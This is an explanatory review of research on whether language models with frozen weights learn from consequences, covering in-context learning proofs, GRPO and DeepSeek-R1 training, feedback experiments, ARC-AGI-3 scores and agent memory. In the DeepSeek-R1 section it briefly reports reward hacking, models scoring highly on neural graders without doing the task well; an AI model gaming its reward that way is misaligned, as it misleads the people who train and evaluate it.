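Another line of work blurs the distinction between context and weights by analyzing the transformer block itself. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that a simplified block given the context produces the same output as it would without the context but with slightly different weights. In a special case with linear regression, the difference in weights is exactly one step of gradient descent. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks and checks it on small regression tasks.

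The equivalence doesn't show that the model has become better at anything, though someone who thinks that learning requires a change of weights might accept it as such a change. The algebra works for any text that affects the output, whether a shopping list or a worked example. The implied weights also disappear as soon as the text leaves the context.

### Learning from actions instead of supplied answers

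In the regression example, the context already contained the correct *y* values, whereas an agent has to act first and then interpret what happens.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that one layer of linear attention can perform an update of SARSA, a reinforcement learning algorithm. SARSA estimates how much reward each action will lead to and corrects the estimate when the outcome is better or worse than expected. The layer receives a record of actions and rewards and returns corrected estimates. The agent acts on them, which produces a new record for the layer to process. The paper also proves that training can find the right weights if it starts close enough to them and uses SARSA's updates as targets. On small random problems outside the training data, the trained layers closely followed SARSA.

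SARSA needs a numerical reward, but the agent whose migration failed got an error message. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) covers any kind of feedback, including compiler errors and search results. It describes an interactive learner using a state that summarises the evidence so far, a rule for updating the state and a rule for choosing the next action. For the migration, the state would include what the agent knows about the table. After the database rejected the migration, the agent would add to the state that some rows have no region.

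The theorem covers every learner of this form that has a finite list of actions and smooth enough rules. For any such learner and any number of rounds *H* set in advance, some transformer with frozen weights chooses actions with almost the same probabilities as the learner. If the probabilities differ by at most ε in every round and scores run from 0 to *B*, the expected final scores differ by at most *B* × *H* × ε. With scores from 0 to 1, 50 rounds and an ε of 0.001, the transformer's expected final score is at most 0.05 below the learner's.

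The number of rounds has to be set in advance because the transformer in the proof may need more layers for a longer task. A real model has the same number of layers however long the task is. Related constructions have similar restrictions. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a fixed-weight transformer by Hu and colleagues that can imitate many algorithms on request, but its designers must first choose the class of functions, the accuracy and the number of algorithms it can chain together.

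Wu and colleagues also trained transformers on a game in which the player pays for clues before guessing a hidden answer. Models rewarded for the final outcome learned different strategies from models rewarded for intermediate steps, and the differences also appeared in a pretrained language model. So the rewards used in training may keep a transformer from learning from feedback in the best way, even when it is capable of doing so.

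### Limited memory and cleared contexts

A fixed-weight learner must store everything it learns in its activity or its context, and both are limited. The coin is an easy case because the learner can keep two counts instead of the whole history. Ortega and colleagues note that without such shortcuts, the number of histories a learner must tell apart grows exponentially with their length. They also warn that a trained network may fail on sequences longer than those it was trained on. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gives some idea of how much text a skill might need. It proves that a fixed transformer can imitate a second neural network whose weights are written into the prompt. The prompt length guaranteed to be enough grows with the ranks of the second network's weight matrices, which roughly measure how much independent structure they contain.

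The networks of 2016 also forgot everything between games, because both groups deliberately cleared their activity. Evidence about the old machines didn't apply to the new ones. But an operator could save the activity instead. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) gives the weights of a transformer that carries a single block of numbers from one round to the next. That block is enough for the transformer to run the weighted majority algorithm, which follows the advice of several experts and reduces the influence of any expert who turns out to be wrong. Models therefore lose what they learned when a session ends because of how people run them, not because their weights are fixed. However, commercial agents mostly save written notes, and a proof about a block of numbers doesn't establish that notes can preserve as much.

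### Whether a frozen model can be a continual learner

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means for an agent never to stop learning. It treats an agent as a rule that turns its history, meaning everything that has happened so far, into probabilities for the next action. Given a chosen set of agents, called a basis, it describes an agent as switching between members of the set as it gains experience. The agent "reaches" the basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like one member for ever. An agent is a continual learner if switching between members of the basis can generate it but it never reaches the basis.

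Their example of a basis is a neural network, with one member for each possible setting of the weights. A frozen language model is one of those members from the start, so by this definition it is not a continual learner. Adding a folder of notes makes no difference if every member of the basis has the same folder and the same software for using it.

A different basis can reverse the verdict. Suppose the slot-machine network of Wang and colleagues plays an endless series of games, and the basis consists of players who pull each lever with a fixed probability. The network learns to pull mostly the left lever in one game and mostly the right in another, so it never settles on fixed probabilities. Relative to this basis, it is a continual learner even though its weights are still frozen. For a coding agent with notes, each member of the basis could be the agent with one particular set of notes.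 The agent would then be a continual learner as long as it kept revising its notes in ways that changed its behaviour, and would stop being one if the notes became permanent.

Abel and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the basis. They suspect that any definition of continual learning needs some such reference point, and they argue that practical constraints usually suggest a sensible one. The weights are the obvious choice for a model on its own, but there seems to be little reason to consider only the weights when a product combines a model with a memory.

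The definition also requires change but not improvement. An agent that cycled through old notes on a fixed schedule, regardless of what happened to it, could qualify. The slot-machine network does qualify, although it starts from nothing in every game and so doesn't improve from one game to the next. Abel and colleagues address performance separately, by defining a class of problems in which all the best agents are continual learners. In their example, an agent moves around a grid whose walls and rewards change without warning, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. A learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank to zero.

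### What the proofs leave to experiment

The theorems guarantee that some settings of a large transformer's weights would make it write a safe migration after the database rejects the first one. A customer can't learn from them whether a developer has trained such a model or one that would submit the same faulty script again. Training may not find the better weights even in a simple game, where Duan and colleagues' network learned a worse strategy than one it could represent.

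Researchers could find out by using a control like the one Wang and colleagues used. They can measure the gain by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the results of its earlier attempts. They can then repeat the experiment with unfamiliar kinds of failure, or in a new session where only the agent's notes remain.

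## Outcome-based reinforcement learning in training environments

Before release, language models learn from the consequences of their actions through outcome-based reinforcement learning. For the migration task, the training environment could be a copy of a company's code with a well-filled customer database. The checker could be a program that scores the model's attempts by running each script and then inspecting the tables. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy, so a script that ruins the database does no lasting damage.

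### Scoring a group of attempts

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same task and computes a number called the advantage:

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Suppose the model writes eight migrations and two pass. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

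*pass: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73*

*failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58*

The update raises the probability of the words in the two passing scripts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures. A rarer success has a stronger effect, so if only one of the eight scripts had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65. Two other terms in the algorithm limit how far a single update can move the model and how far the model can drift from an earlier version of itself.

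If all eight scripts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. One script may have had a single wrong word while another deleted half the customers, but with a pass-or-fail reward both score 0. A model that writes a working script once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight in 92% of groups, so it learns most slowly from the tasks it is worst at.

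GRPO also applies a single advantage to each whole attempt. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and passes, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented a large training run of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, began as a base model, trained only to predict text, and underwent reinforcement learning without first being trained on example solutions. At each step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised this to 86.7%.

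The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format, but the model wrote longer answers as training went on, and it more often checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

DeepSeek chose tasks that a program could check, including 26,000 maths questions with known answers, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, and bugs from real software projects that came with tests. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because in large-scale training models find ways to score highly without doing the task well, which is a form of reward hacking. Writing and general helpfulness have no exact checker, so DeepSeek did use neural graders for them when training the released model, R1, but only in the last 400 steps. DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on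 software engineering because the tests took so long to run.

*DeepSeek-R1* ends by predicting that such methods could solve any task a verifier can effectively evaluate, however hard the task is for people. The case of eight failures suggests that the model must also succeed sometimes, since confirming that every attempt failed gives it no success to build on. DeepSeek says the base model could produce plausible solutions for training to reinforce because it had been exposed to a great deal of maths and code.

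### Whether the training adds new ability

If the base model could already produce the solutions, reinforcement learning may only have made them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the practice problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

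Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school maths questions, a base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that current training helps a model more reliably find solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to find some that it previously could.

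That would still be learning from consequences, which requires a lasting change in behaviour but not a new ability. It would also be useful to users, who rarely have 256 attempts and a way to tell which one is right. The dispute matters more for how far a model can go beyond the human text it was first trained on.

Two studies from 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the school maths problems it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The paper also found a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but replaced its first choice of word or word fragment with the trained model's wherever the two differed. These replacements,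 at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain.

Training therefore changed little, but it did more than make the base model more confident in its existing preferences. When Zhang and colleagues increased that confidence directly, the AIME scores didn't consistently improve. The mixture of the two models also kept more of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

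In other experiments, trained models solved problems that the base model never had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model on a family of artificial problems on which it failed every time in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved the whole family. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training improves small steps that the model can already do some of the time, and the improved steps combine into full solutions. For example, if a problem takes ten independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about six times in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or a more reliable old one depends largely on how "new ability" is defined.

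Cai and colleagues expanded the range of maths problems that models could solve, though with outside help. They found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems solvable within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the improvement must come from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training on a stronger model's solutions can expand what a model can solve.

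Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction with an environment over many turns might give different results from maths questions. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a search agent and tested it on 100 questions that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 and the base model solved 77. The agent solved five questions that the base model had not, and failed one that the base model had solved. This is weak evidence that training added new abilities, because three maths problems also became solvable and three were lost, even though the training included no maths. The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. A third model, trained on expert searches for the same training questions, solved only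 73. Of the ten questions that only one of these two trained models solved, the agent that had learned from its own attempts solved nine.

### Better recovery without better first steps

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training on tasks that take many turns. They compared a model before and after training in identical situations from a coding benchmark and a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole. The trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%.

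The trained model's better recovery also helped it finish more tasks. Starting from the same errors, it finished 38.5% of the coding tasks and 51.3% of the games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the base model. But with few turns available, its overall advantage shrank, and it did worse than the base model on some tasks.

One likely reason is that outcome-based training reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including errors the model later repairs. In the grid game, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of each move, rewarding individual moves greatly reduced the problem. Varying the number of turns during training also helped, and it is more practical because few real tasks allow such a calculation.

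An agent trained this way may get much better at repairing a migration script that the database has rejected, but be no more likely to write a safe one on the first attempt. This is useful as long as the database rejects bad scripts, but if it accepts one that destroys data, repairing the script comes too late. Zhu and colleagues single out database operations as a case where each action has to be right.

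### What deployment lacks

| | Training environment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | The software resets everything | Lost data or a lost customer may not come back |
| Attempts at one task | Often 8 or 16 | Usually one |
| Verdict | Tests or a known answer | An error message, a complaint or nothing |
| Parallel copies | Results from many copies feed one update | Sessions run separately and change no weights |
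| Delay | Short enough for thousands of updates | Sometimes weeks or months |
| Choice of tasks | People pick tasks that a checker can score | The work of a particular company decides |

Most of these differences would matter even if a deployed model's weights could change. GRPO could not learn from a single attempt, because the mean of a group of one is the attempt's own reward, so the advantage is always 0. Other algorithms can, such as PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual result with the prediction. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this uses more memory and computation, and that the final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished answer that the model may still revise.

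Some kinds of work resemble training conditions much more closely than others. A coding agent can copy a database, try several scripts on the copy and discard the failures, so it has resets, repeated attempts and quick feedback. An assistant helping a tenant negotiate with a landlord has none of these, because the tenant sends one letter and the landlord's answer depends on many things besides the letter's wording.

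### Whether people can build enough environments

Amodei expects that a broad enough range of practice tasks and in-context learning will together make up for these differences. Sutton and Javed doubt this, for different reasons.

Sutton's reason is that mathematics, which he described to Patel as "more like standard planning", differs from the empirical world. On this view, R1-Zero's AIME scores are weak evidence of how well the same method would work in an office. Results from coding and search are better evidence, since an agent often can't work out in advance what a program will do or what a document contains. But the environments in these experiments were small. Zhai and colleagues' agent, for instance, had ten paragraphs to search for each question.

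Javed objects that people remain the bottleneck. He gave Sequoia Capital the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Before it could train on simulated data, experts would have to work out which data to simulate. Huang suggested that developers could judge which data is good by measuring improvement. Javed asked in reply who would generate the data if the engineers at all the AI companies went on vacation. Sutton added that any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and gave other people's thoughts and the wear in a robot's motors as examples of what it leaves out.

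This argument is strong for knowledge specific to one place, such as what a particular client is likely to object to, but weaker for general habits. Checking whether a table already has rows is good practice in every company, and a model can learn to do it from invented databases. It is harder to say whether practice can also prepare a model for facts that nobody put into the simulation.

### Training a model to adapt

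Training can reward the model for learning during the task. The slot-machine networks of 2016 were trained this way, and researchers have since applied the same method to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt earns no reward, no matter how much it revealed. If the reward covers several attempts in a row, exploring on the first can lead to a higher reward by helping the model succeed on the third.

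In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. The model played each puzzle or opponent three times, with the record of the earlier rounds in its context, and its reward was the number of successes. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the model on mazes and Mastermind, a code-guessing game, neither of which had appeared in training. The table gives the success rate on the third try.

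| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games | 45% | 21% |
| After training across three rounds | 55% | 59% |

Ordinary training improved the model's performance in the maze but made it slightly worse at Mastermind, and its success rate levelled off or fell from one round to the next. The model trained across rounds kept improving. After failing in a maze, it also explored more new positions on its next try than the other two models. A larger, 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

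These results weaken Javed's objection without removing it. People still had to build the five games and define success, but they didn't have to know the layout of the mazes or even that there would be mazes. However, the improvement lasted only until the context ended, when the model lost everything it had found out. Its context window of about 32,000 tokens had room for only three tries at the same maze.

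Two related methods, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and *MAGE* (2026), train the agent to write a reflection after each attempt and read it before the next. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents in a similar way and reports relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% across eight benchmarks.

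*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) comes closer to how commercial coding agents store notes, because it gives the model ordinary files to write in. It rewards the model only for completing its tasks, and the model learned to save notes and read them back after its context was cleared. A version with 4 billion weights had a higher average success rate across four test environments than memory systems that involved no training. The notes served only one task and one user, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would write notes that help with later tasks.

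Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, directly tested transfer to new tasks. In their two-model system, an actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks, and a reflector reads the record and rewrites the actor's instructions. The actor then attempts a new batch of tasks of the same type, with one try at each. The researchers used GRPO to train only the reflector, scoring each new set of instructions by how well the actor did when it retried the old batch with them. They tested the reflector on types of task that were not used in its training.

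In one test, the actor had to cool an object and put it somewhere in a simulated house. It succeeded 13.3% of the time with its original instructions, 42.4% with the best instructions from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with the best from a trained one. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require training the reflector. The trained reflector inferred from the failures that the actor should look for the fridge, although no task in its training had involved cooling. Training mattered more in a task that involved moving two objects. With batches of five, the actor succeeded 27.7% of the time with the original instructions, 28.3% with the untrained reflector and 41.2% with the trained one.

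Transfer to a very different setting was less reliable. Shalev and colleagues trained reflectors on a grid-based adventure game, then tested them in the simulated house. With batches of five, the trained reflector beat the untrained one on four of six types of task, but with batches of three it did worse on all six. The researchers suggest that small batches more often failed completely during training, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from.

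The researchers also used a fixed set of test tasks to pick the best of ten sets of instructions, and reported the scores for that set. This inflates the gain over the original instructions, but not the difference between trained and untrained reflectors. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that a company using such a system on real work might have no test set it could run repeatedly. The company would also have to find out which jobs had gone well, whereas in the experiment the reflector read a record that marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

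## Experiments on correction within a single conversation or task

The coding agent's second migration script may work because the error message showed that some customers have no region, which the agent didn't know. It may also work just because the agent had another attempt and more computation, in which case the agent would have succeeded without the message. Or the agent may have revised its belief that the live table looks like the test table, in which case its later scripts in the same session should be safer too.

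Researchers can separate these causes by comparing retries with and without feedback. Any improvement without feedback shows the effect of an extra attempt. If the model gets the same number of retries with feedback, any further improvement comes from the information in the feedback. Researchers can test whether the model has revised a belief by giving it false feedback and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly, or by giving it a new problem to which the same lesson applies.

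### Retrying with and without feedback

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how well a larger and a smaller model revise faulty answers with and without a user's criticism. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the criticism and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed it in 26% and 53%. On 2,000 answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, the rates rose from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one when the criticism was included.

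Most of the larger model's success therefore came from the extra attempt. Without the control, a reader could easily have credited the criticism with all 89%. The control may slightly overstate the effect of the extra attempt, since asking a model to improve an answer hints that something is wrong with it.

### Near-ideal feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how much models improve when they receive near-ideal feedback. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three of Meta's Llama models on nine tasks, including competition maths, general knowledge, graduate-level science and long multiplication. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and the full solution if there was one, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with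 its earlier answers and the feedback in its context.

The researchers compared each model's accuracy with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback it received. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target. Even the best models ended 15–25% short on AIME and 3–8% short on GPQA, the science test. In a version of multiplication with altered rules, no model got above 20%.

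The researchers also ran the Llama models with only a statement that the answer was wrong, to measure what the explanations contributed. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.7% on AIME with that statement alone and 73.3% with explanations. On GPQA, it scored 85.9% and 96.5% respectively. The number of attempts was the same, so the difference comes from the information in the explanations. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is eight problems. The explanations also came from a tutor with access to the correct answer, which deployed agents rarely have. When a database rejects a script, the error message identifies the fault but not how to fix it, so this feedback falls between the two.

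Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to "feedback resistance". A second model put between 63% and 100% of the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved in this category, depending on the task. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. "Resistance" may be too strong for some cases, since a model can accept a hint and still be unable to finish a hard maths problem.

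The word fits the multiple-choice questions better. Models often returned to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong. On a question with four options, crossing off the rejected ones would guarantee the right answer by the fourth attempt. When the researchers had the Llama 4 models generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed, scores improved but still fell short of the target. So part of the problem was repetition, which software can prevent without changing which answers the model favors. The researchers didn't find out what causes the rest. Models were no more likely to keep failing when they were more confident or when the subject was more familiar, and different models kept failing different questions.

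### Early assumptions that persist

Users often add a detail that makes an earlier answer wrong without saying that it is wrong, so the model has to notice. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six tasks such as writing a Python function or a database query, into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time.

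One of the instructions says that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that two melt every 15 minutes and that he needs 60. A model given all of this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the piecemeal version, the model may be told about the melting last, and if it has already answered "three hours", it has to drop that answer.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct database query 97.3% of the time from the complete instruction and 43.8% of the time from the pieces. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, so more computation didn't solve the problem. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they scored 95.1% as high as with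 the original instruction, so the rewording wasn't the cause either. Models also had more chances in the piecemeal condition, because they could answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was right.

The models' best runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those first answers.

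Another comparison in the same work nearly isolates the effect of the earlier conversation. At the end of some piecemeal conversations, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 59.1% without the repetition. But it scored 90.9% when a conversation began with all the pieces in one message. The model had the same information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. Some of the gap could be due to distraction by a long text rather than a failure to revise a belief. In either case, a user whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one with every detail in the first message, because the new conversation won't contain the model's earlier mistakes.

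Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user intends. This is plausible because nobody told the models in the original experiment that more information would follow, so they may have treated the first message as a complete request. Liu and colleagues report that a method aimed at this misunderstanding considerably reduced the loss in performance across a range of models. This suggests that the problem can be at least partly fixed without changing the models' weights, though it still affected users of the models as released.

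### A number as the only feedback

Some experiments replace the explanation with a reward. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether frozen language models can learn difficult classification tasks from rewards in their context. Models with between 500 million and 70 billion weights improved, although the process was unstable until the researchers adjusted it. Some tests used meaningless labels. A model can't guess from the text which of these labels belongs to which kind of input, so improvement on these tests is good evidence that it used the rewards. The researchers also found that the models had fundamental difficulty reasoning about their errors.

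*Reward Is Enough* (2025) extends the idea to scientific experiments, creative writing and olympiad maths. After each response, the model received a numerical score and tried again with its earlier responses and scores in its context. The responses improved as the context grew, and the paper concludes that the model maximises the score much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would.

A model that improves after seeing its earlier attempts and their scores might have improved without the scores. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* with six models on four benchmarks. They flipped the rewards so that the best attempts received the lowest scores, replaced them with random numbers, or removed them. A model that learns from rewards should get worse when they are flipped. But the improvement stayed almost the same in every condition, even when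 the instructions told the model to explore or to reason about its rewards. Although the models read the rewards, the rewards had little effect on their next attempts.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model treats its past attempts mainly as examples, as in ordinary in-context learning. This is a serious problem for the idea that frozen models learn from consequences in context, because the reward was the model's only information about the consequences of its attempts. The 2016 slot-machine network, by contrast, did no better than chance without its reward.

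One likely reason is that the slot-machine network was trained only to use rewards, whereas a language model is trained mostly to predict text. The task may matter too. A model can often see what is wrong with its own essay or proof, so a score adds little, but it can't tell which of two meaningless labels is right without one. Kwon and colleagues also tested only the simplest setup, in which the model reads the raw record of attempts and rewards. An agent that first had to write down what the rewards implied might use them better.

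### Games without instructions

Newer models have replaced those that Jiang and Laban tested, so the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to current systems. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives a better idea of what changed because successive models have played the same kind of game all year. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, but isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both from the effects of its moves.

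The score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with the number needed by people new to the game. A player gets 100% by finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Blind trial and error therefore lowers the score, which removes much of the benefit of extra attempts.

According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public played each game. *VISTA* (2026) gives the total number of participants as 486. For each level, the organisers ranked the players who finished it by their number of actions and used the middle player's count (the third of four or five, for example) as the baseline. Because the baseline excludes players who didn't finish the level, it is probably a little better than an average person's performance.

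In the spring, the leading models could hardly play. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The organisers reviewed 160 replays and found that models sometimes abandoned correct hypotheses or kept wrong ones. In one common failure, a model understood what a move did but misunderstood the game as a whole. This resembles the early assumptions models made in the conversations Laban and colleagues studied, except that here the evidence against the assumption came from the model's own actions.

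By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Many smaller models were still below 10%. But the list combines scores from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, give scores from both harnesses for three models.

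| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in the standard harness, 81.2%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. Comparing only scores from the standard harness still shows a large improvement, from 7.8% in July to 81.2% in December.

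Memory explains much of the difference between the columns. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the provider adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. Access to what had already happened helped more than extra computation on each move. Memory also helped GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed its history. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

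Some of the early failures may also have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games that follow the original logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The researchers couldn't translate the spatial puzzles exactly, but the result suggests that models had trouble both reading the grid and working out the rules.

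Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, improved the results by having the model revise its beliefs explicitly. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play and correct it when it fails. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without changing their weights, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with the harness and 13.33% without it. Some of this performance came from reruns, in which the researchers used a stronger model or setting on every game that had scored below 80 and kept the better result.

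GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being forced to. In a harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve the mazes in one game, added rules for combat and for guards that move, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what it observed. This partly answers Sutton's objection that a model won't change when its prediction fails. Astra's weights didn't change, but it could use a failed prediction to correct its program, and the correction affected its later moves.

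Astra also learned from less experience than people did. In the provider adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even when they solved a game. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. The scores don't show whether Astra can explore unfamiliar situations in general or had practised on many similar games before release.

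ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are much simpler than the real world, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, so one observation may be enough to refute a wrong idea. A landlord's reply to a letter is much weaker evidence about the letter, and an assistant that revised its beliefs after each reply could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

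## Tests of agents that carry memory from task to task

A coding agent that fixes a database migration script after an error may still repeat the error when it writes a script for another table a week later. Whether it does depends on what it carries into the new session. Researchers test this by giving an agent a series of related tasks and letting it keep a record of the earlier ones. The best experiments also run the same agent with its memory wiped before every task. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, so any improvement has to come from stored text and files.

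### Four kinds of memory

In the simplest design, the software gives the model the full record of earlier tasks, including every command, error message and score, before each new one. When the agent starts on the orders table, it can read the failed script, the database's error message and the script that worked. No important detail is lost, because nothing is summarized. But the model has to find the relevant passage itself, each call costs more as the record grows, and eventually the record no longer fits in the context window.

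A notepad is a shorter form of memory. The model updates a page of notes as it works, and the software inserts the page into the next input, so the model has to select what to keep.

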